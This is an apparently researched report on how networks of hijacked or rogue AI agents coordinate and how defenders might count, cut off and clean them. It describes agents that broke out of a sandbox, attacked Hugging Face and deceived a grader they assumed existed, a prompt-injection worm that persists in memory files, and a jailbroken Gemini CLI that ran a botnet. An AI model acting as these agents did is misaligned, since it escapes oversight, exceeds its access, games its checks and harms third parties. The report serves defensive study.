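In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter after a match 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time. A letter that was slightly ahead therefore matched more often and gained more users, which is how the agents came to agree on one.

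Testing one agent alone did not predict the winner. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time on its first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third game the share had risen to 56.3 percent, because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. Over many games, this small preference made M the usual winner.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave the other letter, to test how many it took to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent (16 of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

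A group of agents can therefore agree on a choice that nobody made for it. But the researchers supplied the game, the list of letters and the reward for matching, and the agents in each group were copies of one model. Choosing between equally good letters is also much easier than choosing a target and planning an attack, where the members might have reasons to disagree.

### Consensus and leader election in larger networks

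In a real network, an agent may be able to contact only a few others. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on several tasks under that restriction. In the consensus task, all the agents had to give the same answer, 0 or 1. In the leader election task, exactly one agent had to declare itself the leader. In a third task, the agents had to choose from a limited number of roles so that no two agents that could contact each other had the same one.

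The agents exchanged messages in rounds. For consensus and leader election, they had 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart.

This is enough time for a simple method. In every round, each agent passes on the alphabetically first name it has heard, including its own. After *D* rounds, all the agents are passing on the same name, and the agent with that name is the leader. The leader could then choose 0 or 1, and its choice would reach everyone in another *D* rounds. But the agents had to think of such a method and agree to use it during the rounds themselves.

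| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Dividing up roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |

The better models almost always agreed on a number or a leader, but often failed to divide up roles, which a group must do to avoid duplicating work. Some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out. In others, agents adopted a method without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbours told them, including mistakes about how the network was connected.

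Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of up to 100 agents, where its success rate fell to nearly zero on every task. The groups of 200 did settle on a letter in the naming game, but under different conditions. Those agents could meet anyone and keep playing until they matched, whereas the agents in *AgentsNet* had a fixed set of neighbours and a deadline.

The scoring was also strict, because one wrong answer counted as failure for the whole network. If each agent independently had a 97 percent chance of answering correctly, a group of 16 would succeed 61 percent of the time and a group of 100 only 5 percent. A botnet does not need every machine to succeed, since a flood of traffic from 97 machines out of 100 would do nearly as much damage as one from all of them. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so the near-zero result is weak evidence of what current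 models could do.

### When some members are hostile

Defenders and rival criminals would probably try to join a network of hijacked agents, so its members would have to reach agreement while some of them lied. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for a member that may send any message, including different lies to different neighbours.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports hundreds of simulations in which agents had to agree on a number. Every agent could message every other, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even without hostile agents, the groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few hostile (Byzantine) agents lowered the success rate further. In most failures, the group ran out of time or stopped getting closer to an answer. Hostile agents seldom tricked a group into accepting a wrong number.

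Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that agents could fail to agree even in networks where agreement is provably possible. More time did not solve the problem. Adding a conventional filter to the agents helped, but how much depended on how well connected the network was.

Filters of this kind typically discard the most extreme values. Suppose an agent receives 10, 11 and 12 from honest neighbours and 90 from a hostile one. The average of all four is 30.75. If the agent first drops the highest and lowest values, the average is 11.5, close to the 11 it would get from the honest neighbours alone.

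Agreement can also break down when no member is hostile. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may disappear in the next. A group therefore needs a rule for when to end discussion.

These results suggest that agents could make joint choices more easily if the procedure were written in advance. An intruder could include a voting rule, a filter and a deadline in the planted text. The agents would then use that procedure to choose their own targets, and the intruder could disappear. There seems to be no published test of this with hijacked agents.

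### How much of Moltbook did people direct?

Moltbook is a public forum, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. It might be a good place to look for unplanned cooperation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the forum as having no human users in the loop.

People can still influence what is posted on a forum meant only for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people got past the check meant to keep them out, and used the forum for large spam campaigns and posts containing prompt injections. Genuine agents also follow configuration files written by their owners, which can set their opinions, style and subjects. Some owners leave their agents much more freedom than others.

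"Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity, was an early sensation on the forum. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that public posts cannot show how much of this apparent agent culture came from the agents and how much from people prompting them.

The agents did not cooperate much in any case. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they rarely responded to agents that had responded to them, hardly ever argued, and seldom carried information beyond the forum. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that their exchanges may only superficially imitate human ones, or that agents' social behaviour may take a form researchers do not yet recognise.

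Changes in the agents' instructions had far more effect than anything the agents wrote to one another. *Form Without Function* found that new hard limits changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. So a forum of two million agents can depend heavily on whoever writes the rules. Its database may also be a single point of failure. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites reports that Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access keys and that anyone could take control of any agent through the database. An intruder who took over many agents this way would have a conventional botnet with a central server, although the forum might look leaderless.

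### OpenAI's agents choose a target

The best evidence that agents can jointly choose new tactics comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack began.

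OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. Each had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, but this was impossible for many of them. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed that they could all create folders on the same internal server. On 8 July one of them asked for help in a folder's name, and others replied the same way. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

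OpenAI had given the agents the ultimate aim of passing the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They found the target and the methods themselves. At first they helped one another with their tasks. Then they began to look for ways to fool the program they assumed would grade them, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly because its files might reveal how the grading worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in.

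They did this without a vote. Agents posted discoveries, and others switched to whatever looked promising. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, only 25 included an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining. The group therefore did not need the unanimity that *AgentsNet* required.

#### Leaders that nobody appointed

The group had leaders, though. The agent that started the board was running out of its computing budget when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The older agent passed on its notes, and the newcomer began to assign work to others, who often delegated parts of it. While active, the newcomer issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*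 (2026) calls the result a sprawling hierarchy.

This was not strictly a leaderless network, because some members issued orders. But no human led it, so authorities could not have taken it down by arresting the person in charge, and one agent could replace another as coordinator within hours.

The agents also worked out rules for dealing with one another. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from changing something it was using, or VETO to block a plan. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The system did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied.

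Some agents gave up their own chances of passing the test to help the group. Agents appointed as "recruiters" looked for others that were nearly out of budget and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to postpone, another urged it to keep its word because the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone through with the experiment.

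Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they relied on to search the enormous record made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated. The main facts are fairly secure, because the messages survive and the investigators could trace most of them to particular agents.

### Would copies of one model need to talk?

Copies of a model have the same training, so they may react to the same situation in the same way. If so, a thousand hijacked agents might pick the same target without communicating. Defenders would then have no messages to intercept and no coordinator to remove.

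There is some evidence that agents can arrive at the same choice independently. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because most agents chose it before playing any games. Different coding assistants often invented the same false account names in the HalluSquatting tests. About 95 percent of the agents on the July message board were copies of a single model. The board's founder did not know that other agents had set up a different board on the same server a few hours earlier. Later, two agents independently thought of giving each agent its own mailbox. The first agent's mailbox stayed empty, but the second agent's version caught on.

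The agents' parallel inventions may have causes other than their being identical copies, since they also had the same tools and the same problem. OpenAI's agents had also been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the model may have learned the technique in training.

Identical training helps agents coordinate much less when no option stands out. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents split almost evenly on their first move, so two copies that could not communicate would have matched about half the time, as expected by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an intruder normally cannot change the setting that controls this randomness on someone else's agent.

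The German wiki shows both tendencies. Agents there made up 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* reports that about half the names alluded to OpenAI. Later agents could have copied this style from earlier ones, however.

Copies can share mistakes too. The agents in July went to great lengths to deceive a grader they thought would read the record of their work, but according to Wijk and colleagues, no such grader existed. The agents had already worked out the answers the test required and could have earned full marks by submitting them. It is unclear whether each agent made the mistake about the grader on its own after reading the same paper about the test, or whether they picked it up from the board.

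Similar habits also make agents easier to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. He and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

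Those sites are weak evidence of coordination. Most contain only a few posts, much of the activity is unconfirmed, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. The sites do suggest that agents will look for more than one place to meet. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the people who discovered the wiki, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried various venues and approaches.

### From one company's agents to hijacked ones

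None of this evidence involves hijacked agents. Agents that an intruder had hijacked one by one would often lack the conditions that helped OpenAI's agents cooperate. The right-hand column below is inference.

| Condition | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 95% copies of one model | Whatever each owner chose |
| Aim | The same kind of test for all | Different work for each owner, plus the planted text |
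| Meeting place | One internal server | A chat, mailbox or website that somebody else can close |
| Running time | Up to several days | Often short sessions, started by a request or a schedule |
| Access | Restricted until agents broke out | The owner's email, files and accounts from the start |

The common aim may matter most. OpenAI's agents had similar problems, so one agent's discovery was useful to hundreds of others. A hijacked agent meant to sort invoices gains nothing from helping a stranger's agent, and would cooperate only as far as the planted text persuaded it to. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which could partly explain their willingness to cooperate. Commercial assistants may not have had similar training.

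Short sessions are a problem because an agent forgets whatever it has not saved. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. We cannot tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators and how much from losing so many members. But the messages stayed on the board, and after 13 July a new set of agents found it and adopted some of the earlier group's methods. A network of hijacked agents could survive interruptions in the same way if its members kept notes on a site they could all read, though whoever ran the site could delete them.

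Without a shared record, the agents would have to pass plans along in their own words, and in the AgentWorm tests this rewording weakened the instructions. But unlike OpenAI's agents, hijacked agents already have real accounts, so they could message one another without first breaking out of anything.

### Who would hold the key?

Hijacked agents would also have trouble telling fellow members from defenders. Anyone who can write a convincing message can pose as a member, or as many members at once in a Sybil attack. Since agents tend to accept what their neighbours tell them, a false member could do considerable damage to the network.

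On 13 July one of OpenAI's agents reported that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Within about an hour, agents had begun to sign important messages. An agent would create a pair of keys, publish the public one next to its name, and sign later messages with the secret one. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

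These signatures proved only that two messages came from the same source, not that the source belonged to the group. Nobody had vouched for the keys, so a defender could have published one too.

Voting would not solve this. If the group acted only on plans signed by a majority of its keys, and 19 keys were genuine, a defender who published 20 more would hold a majority and could approve or block any plan.

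The planted text could instead include one public key for every agent to trust, as Sality's program did. Only the holder of the matching secret key could then issue orders, which would shut out false members but give the network a leader. The holder might be an agent instead of a person, in which case the key would probably sit in a file on some owner's computer. Anyone who found it could sign an order to stop, much as somebody did with Mozi's key in 2023.

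## How could hijacked agents be cleared, and where does the botnet precedent fail?

Defenders taking down a peer-to-peer botnet usually count the bots, then cut the links between them, and in a few cases also remove the malware. Nobody seems to have tried any of these steps on a network of hijacked agents, so predictions about how each would go are based on the botnet record and a few laboratory worms.

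### Counting with decoy agents

Defenders counted Sality's bots with sensors, machines that joined the network and waited for bots to contact them. The counterpart for AI agents would be a decoy agent with an invented owner, which would join the same chats as real agents, install popular skills, read whatever email arrived, and record any text containing instructions for it. A Sality sensor had to reproduce the botnet's message format exactly, whereas a decoy agent would only have to read ordinary language. Agents infected with AgentWorm passed their instructions to newcomers in a chat, so a decoy that joined a chat with an infected agent might receive them soon.

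Decoys would miss many infected agents, but two separate sets of decoys could give an estimate of the total. Suppose the first set detects 5,000 infected agents and the second detects 4,000, with 2,000 detected by both. The second set has detected 40 percent of the agents that the first set found. If it has also detected 40 percent of all infected agents, the total is 4,000 ÷ 0.4, or 10,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate would probably be too low, because agents in busy chats would tend to be detected by both sets, while an agent that only handles one person's email might never encounter a decoy.

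If an intruder hijacked each agent separately, through a web page or a document, the agents might not contact one another. Defenders would then depend on companies' records of who downloaded a skill, visited a page or sent the planted text to a language model.

Searching those records for planted text would be harder than searching a computer for a bot. CrowdStrike published a rule that detects the larger Sality network's malware by searching a computer's memory for the operator's public key, which is the same 128 bytes in every infection. But agents may reword planted text as they pass it on, so a search for an exact phrase would miss some copies. A looser search would also match messages from people who were only discussing the attack.

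### Cutting the links

Sality's peer lists had no use except to run the botnet, so defenders could overwrite them without depriving the owners of anything. An agent's links are its owner's mailbox, chats and shared files. Zha and Wang, whose worm crossed between agent products, tested what happens when an agent loses some of its permissions:

| Permissions removed | Does the infection persist? | Does it spread? |
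|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sending messages | Yes | No |
| Writing files | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

In Zha and Wang's test on one product, only the last setting stopped the worm completely, and it also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

Defenders might do better to cut the links between hijacked agents through the companies that carry them. A chat service could delete messages that contain the planted text, and a skill market could withdraw a malicious skill. Such companies can usually act on their own services without a court order, as Google could when Glassworm misused its calendar. Sality's bots communicated directly with each other, with no such company in between.

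There could be many such companies, though. OpenAI's agents apparently left messages on several websites besides the German wiki. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agents also targeted RubyGems, a library of downloadable software packages, and that researchers had linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there. The companies would also be unable to cut some links. A chat service cannot filter messages that it cannot decrypt, and withdrawing a skill from a market does not remove the copies that owners have already installed.

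Defenders would again have to choose between partitioning and sinkholing. If a chat service closed an infected channel, the text would stop spreading there, but defenders could no longer see which accounts were sending it. A service that kept the channel open and removed only the infected messages would have a record of the senders and could warn their owners.

### Removing the stored text

Cutting links would leave the planted text in the agents' files, and AgentWorm's instructions survived every restart in the tests. In the three products they examined, Zha and Wang found 11, 12 and 8 places where an agent saves text and later reads it back. An owner who cleaned only the most obvious file could leave planted text in the others, as well as in old emails and chats that the agent might read again.

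The agent itself is a poor choice for finding the planted text, because it would have to read the text, and reading is how the text takes effect. Zha and Wang distinguish an "exposed" read, in which a file's contents reach the language model, from an "opaque" read, in which an ordinary program inspects the file and reports only a limited result, such as whether the file has changed. Opaque reads are safe because the text never reaches the model.

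A careful owner would therefore stop the agent, restore its files from a copy made before the infection, remove unfamiliar skills and change any passwords the agent could use. The agent would lose whatever it had legitimately learned since that copy. Owners without a copy would have to search the agent's notes for planted instructions, which is possible even for non-programmers because the instructions are in ordinary language. Few people could do the same with an infected Windows program.

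#### Keeping the text from returning

A cleaned agent can catch the worm again from its neighbours. Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, is meant to prevent this by breaking a sequence that every infection needs. In that sequence, text from an outsider enters a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command.

Suppose that an email asks an agent to add a line to its list of routine jobs. RTW-A has four ways to stop the attack:

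- **Fewer powers after reading.** Once the agent has read the email, the software around the model treats the session as contaminated. The agent can still summarise or classify text, but risky actions are refused or need approval.
- **Labels on files.** If the text reaches a file anyway, the software labels the file as tainted and will not show it to the model while the agent can take risky actions.
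- **Sealed settings.** The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only an administrator can do so, through a separate update.
- **Checked memory.** New notes go into a waiting area, and the agent loads them automatically only if they fit a fixed form. Commands and free-form instructions for the future do not fit.

Under the rule for files, a file's history is safe if every read that reaches the model comes before every write that may contain an outsider's text. If R is such a read and W is such a write, the history RRW is safe. RWR is unsafe because the last read could bring the outsider's text back to the model.

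Zha and Wang prove from this that no outsider's text can complete the sequence through any chain of files or agents. The first rule stops text that has just arrived from outside, and the second stops text that comes back through a file. The proof assumes that every relevant read and risky action passes through the software, that the labels are permanent, that the software can tell clean files from outside ones at the start, and that the model can never remove a label itself.

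In the researchers' tests, RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated, apparently without disrupting the agent's normal work. But they tested it on only one of the three products, and they have not published the number of attempts or how much the defence slows an agent down. They also did not report attacks designed to defeat it. This omission matters because AgentWorm, once adapted, often got past another product's security scanner. RTW-A should be harder to get around by rewording, since it restricts what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

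The inconvenience to owners is also uncertain. An assistant that answers email reads text from outsiders all day, so it would often need approval to send a reply. An owner who approved dozens of requests every morning might soon stop reading them.

RTW-A is also better at preventing infections than curing them. If an owner installed it on an infected agent and marked the existing files as clean, it would treat the planted text as clean too. Marking everything as tainted would be safer, but the agent would lose the use of its memory. So the owner still needs a clean copy to start from.

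### Sending a counter-instruction

In the Emotet operation, the bots downloaded a police file through the botnet's own update channel, and the file later ran the same uninstall routine on each computer. Defenders could try something similar by sending hijacked agents a message telling them to delete the planted instructions and inform their owners. If the agents regularly visited one address for orders, as in the Agent Commander demonstration, defenders who took over that address could post the message there. Otherwise they would have to send it through email or chats.

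Such a text would itself be a prompt injection, and a model that had learned to ignore strangers' instructions should ignore it. The hijacked agents have already followed one such text, so they may be more likely to follow another. They might still do only part of what it asked, as some agents did with AgentWorm's instructions. An agent could say it will delete the planted text and then not do it, or delete it from only one of eleven files. The intruder could also include a warning in the planted text to ignore any message about removing it.

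If the agent had to remove any instructions that did not come from its owner, it might also delete the owner's genuine notes by mistake.

Defenders could not easily rule this out by testing. If a counter-instruction did no damage in 100 trials, the true rate of damage could still be 3 percent, because at that rate about one in twenty runs of 100 trials would be harmless. Among 10,000 agents, 3 percent would mean 300 owners with damaged files. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, defenders would need about 30,000 harmless trials, and perhaps a separate set for each model and product. Police code can fail too, as the FBI's Qakbot file sometimes did, but a program normally fails the same way under the same conditions, so a modest number of test computers can reveal most of its faults.

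Agents should not pass the counter-instruction on to one another, because they would probably weaken its wording, as they did with AgentWorm's direct messages.

A software update from the maker of an agent product would be closer to the Emotet uninstall. It could lock the settings files and delete known copies of the planted text, whatever language model the agent used. Moltbook offers some indirect support for this approach, since its agents responded far more to hard limits than to softer guidance. If owners had agreed to updates, an update would also have a clearer legal basis than a counter-instruction, which would change their agents without permission. However, an update would reach only agents whose owners installed it, and a worm that spread between products would require several makers to act.

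### Is the need for a language model a leash?

Unlike an ordinary bot, a hijacked agent needs a language model for every decision. How much this difference matters became part of a public dispute in September 2026.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

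Amodei was thinking of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He argued that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developers' wishes, could have done catastrophic damage. His warning was about a company losing control of its own agents, whereas hijacked agents belong to many owners and start out under an intruder's influence. Franzen reports that Amodei used the warning to argue that AI companies should slow down, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, largely agreed within hours.

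Many security specialists were unconvinced. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the concept and reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Sabin adds that the agents in the July attack had been running without their usual safety filters.

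These are good objections to the words "entire internet", but a swarm could do great harm on a smaller scale. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a worldwide effect by breaking into a few widely used software providers. Glassworm had already used part of this method, planting code in other people's projects through stolen developer accounts.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that a conventional botnet costs its operator little once the machines are infected, but a swarm of hijacked agents needs models and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Attackers who use a commercial model depend on a company that can watch them and cut them off, while those who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves.

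#### Who pays?

The cost half of the argument depends on attackers paying for their own agents, but a hijacked agent runs at its owner's expense. If it checks for instructions every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default, and the planted text adds 2 cents to each check, the owner pays an extra 96 cents a day and may not notice. Across 10,000 agents, the owners pay $9,600 a day and the intruder pays nothing. Criminals already shift their costs in a similar way. In a case Markovic describes, an attacker's agent ran on other people's exposed models.

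Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that an AI system could run on outside computers without the knowledge of the people paying for them (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

Cost would still limit how heavily an intruder could use hijacked agents, though much less than it would limit an attacker running their own. An attack that required thousands of model calls from each agent could reach the owners' spending limits or produce bills that they noticed.

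#### Who can cut them off?

The other half of Lee's argument is stronger. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and the agent must send it a request for each step. The provider can refuse those requests no matter who planted the text or whether anyone is still giving orders, so defenders have a single point of control even if the network has no central server.

Providers would first have to recognise the infected agents. Suppose a provider serves 10 million agents, of which 10,000 are infected, and its filter catches 99 percent of the infected ones but wrongly flags one healthy agent in a thousand. It would flag 9,900 infected agents and 9,990 healthy ones, so about half of the owners it cut off would have healthy agents. The provider could reduce the harm to them by blocking only the suspicious requests, or by warning owners before closing their accounts.

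Blocking can also send attackers elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that in several cases malicious users had switched to open models after running into the safeguards on the company's model, Claude. Those users could choose their model, but someone who hijacks another person's agent normally gets whichever model the owner uses. An agent with enough access might be able to change its own settings, though.

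The original developer can't control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that fears of AI agents spreading across the internet were unrealistic because today's smartest models need huge data centres, and few places can host them. This is a stronger objection to Amodei's scenario, in which agents copy themselves to new machines, than to hijacking, because a hijacked agent already has a working model. Several of the agents that AgentWorm infected used open-weight models. If an owner rents the computing for such a model, the hosting company could cut them off, but nobody has the same control over a small model on an owner's own computer.

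### What each step would reach among 10,000 agents

An invented example shows how the steps might combine. Suppose a planted text has hijacked 10,000 agents, and each has saved a copy of it in its memory files. Of these agents, 4,000 use hosted model A, 2,500 use hosted model B, 1,500 use hosted model C, and 2,000 use an open-weight model on their owners' computers. The text spreads through a skill and shared chats.

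1. **Counting.** The two sets of decoys described earlier identify 7,000 different agents and estimate the total at 10,000.
2. **Cutting links.** The skill market withdraws the skill, and the chat services remove nine in ten infected messages. This slows new infections but cures no agent.
3. **Blocking.** The providers of A and B recognise 90 percent of their infected agents and refuse their requests, which stops 3,600 and 2,250 agents. The provider of C does not respond.
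4. **Cleaning.** Providers A and B warn the owners of the 5,850 blocked agents, and a third of those owners restore clean files.
5. **Switching.** One in ten of the remaining 3,900 owners gets tired of an agent that doesn't work and connects it to C or to the open-weight model. The planted text is still in its memory, so the agent starts following it again.
6. **Counter-instruction.** Defenders send a text to the agents that are still active. It reaches 3,000 of them, and half delete the planted instructions.

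| After this step | Agents acting on the text | Agents storing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cutting links | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocking | 4,150 | 10,000 |
| Cleaning | 4,150 | 8,050 |
| Switching | 4,540 | 8,050 |
| Counter-instruction | 3,040 | 6,550 |

The providers have the largest immediate effect, but blocking alone doesn't remove any text. At the end, 3,510 agents are harmless only because a provider is refusing their requests. Sality's bots are in a similar state, since they still contain the malware and depend on sinkholes to keep them isolated.

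Cutting links could decide whether the outbreak returns, even though it seems to have no effect in the table. In Zhang and colleagues' model of AgentWorm, the number of infected agents is at first multiplied by (1 + *kp*)(1 − γ) in each round, where *k* is the number of contacts per agent, *p* is the chance of infecting each one, and γ is the share of infected agents that owners clean.

Suppose each of the 3,040 active agents meets one other per round and infects it 40 percent of the time, and owners then clean 5 percent of all active agents. If the chat services stopped filtering, the number of active agents would be multiplied each round by 1.4 × 0.95 = 1.33, reaching about 9,500 after four rounds. If the filters stayed on and reduced infections by nine-tenths, the multiplier would be 1.04 × 0.95, or about 0.99, and the number would fall to only about 2,900 over the same four rounds. The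 filters would therefore have to stay on for a long time, unless owners cleaned their agents faster.

The outcome also depends heavily on who cooperates. If provider C had acted like the other two, it would have stopped another 1,350 agents. If all 10,000 agents had used open-weight models at home, the blocking step would have stopped none.

### How much does speed matter?

Defenders had time to act against Sality because its operator could not repair the protocol while they studied it. A case from March 2026 suggests that defenders may have less time in future. A Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, to run a botnet of eight ordinary computers in a dental clinic. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the bots' connections, so he told the agent in one sentence to study the plan for moving to a new server. TrendAI's *Six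 Minutes to Compromise*, an analysis of more than 200 of his sessions by the security company Trend Micro, reports that the new server was running six minutes later. The agent had written the code, set up the server and corrected the errors.

The bots took longer to come back:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The operator gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | The operator returns from a break, and the agent finds no bots connected |
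| 15:12 | The agent discovers that traffic is still being split between the old and new servers |
| 15:22 | The operator has shut down the old server, and all the bots are back |

The whole move therefore took two hours and 40 minutes, including some time when the operator was away. The bots could find the new server because the operator apparently still controlled the internet name and connection service they used. In a takedown, defenders would try to seize both. A new server is of little use if the old bots never contact it, so the case does not show that an operator could recover a sinkholed botnet in six minutes.

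The instructions for the entire operation fit into three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes, so somebody could easily build a replacement. TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but matter less if criminals can rebuild quickly. It advises defenders to block network traffic as well as remove the server, and to watch for attempts to reconnect.

Google's control over the model only partly restrained the operator, who had instructed Gemini to treat him as an authorised security tester. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*, those instructions were in a memory file that the agent loaded at the start of every session, much like the planted text in a hijacked agent. Gemini refused when he asked for an "agent-bomb" that would spread through a network by itself, but it helped him run the botnet for a month.

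In this case an operator's own agent controlled ordinary bots, so it is weak evidence of how fast hijacked agents would adapt without an operator. They would have no command server to move, and their best response to a filter might be to reword the planted text until it got through, which language models can do in seconds. Defenders could also act quickly, since a provider or chat service could apply a new filter to all its users at once. Owners would probably still be the slowest to act, as they were in the botnet takedowns.

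### Who gains from the differences?

| Difference from a peer-to-peer botnet | Who gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents need a provider's model for every step | Defenders | Safeguards have driven some attackers to other models, but nobody has tested a cut-off on a hijacked network |
| Companies run many of the chats and skill markets | Defenders | Inference from their control over their own services |
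| Direct messages weaken as agents reword them | Defenders | Laboratory chains of up to five agents |
| The owner pays for the computing | Attackers | Real thefts of access to models |
| The links and memory files also have legitimate uses | Attackers | Permission tests on one product |
| The planted text may have no fixed wording to search for | Attackers | Rewording in laboratory tests |
| Defenders can send agents instructions in plain language | Unclear | No published test |
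| Agents could rewrite planted text to avoid filters | Unclear | No published test without an operator |

The counter-instruction would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could infect a closed group of agents with a worm like AgentWorm, send them the counter-instruction, and count how many delete the planted text, how many keep it, and how many damage something else. They could then repeat the test with a warning against counter-instructions added to the planted text, to see whether defenders could still rely on the method once attackers expected it.
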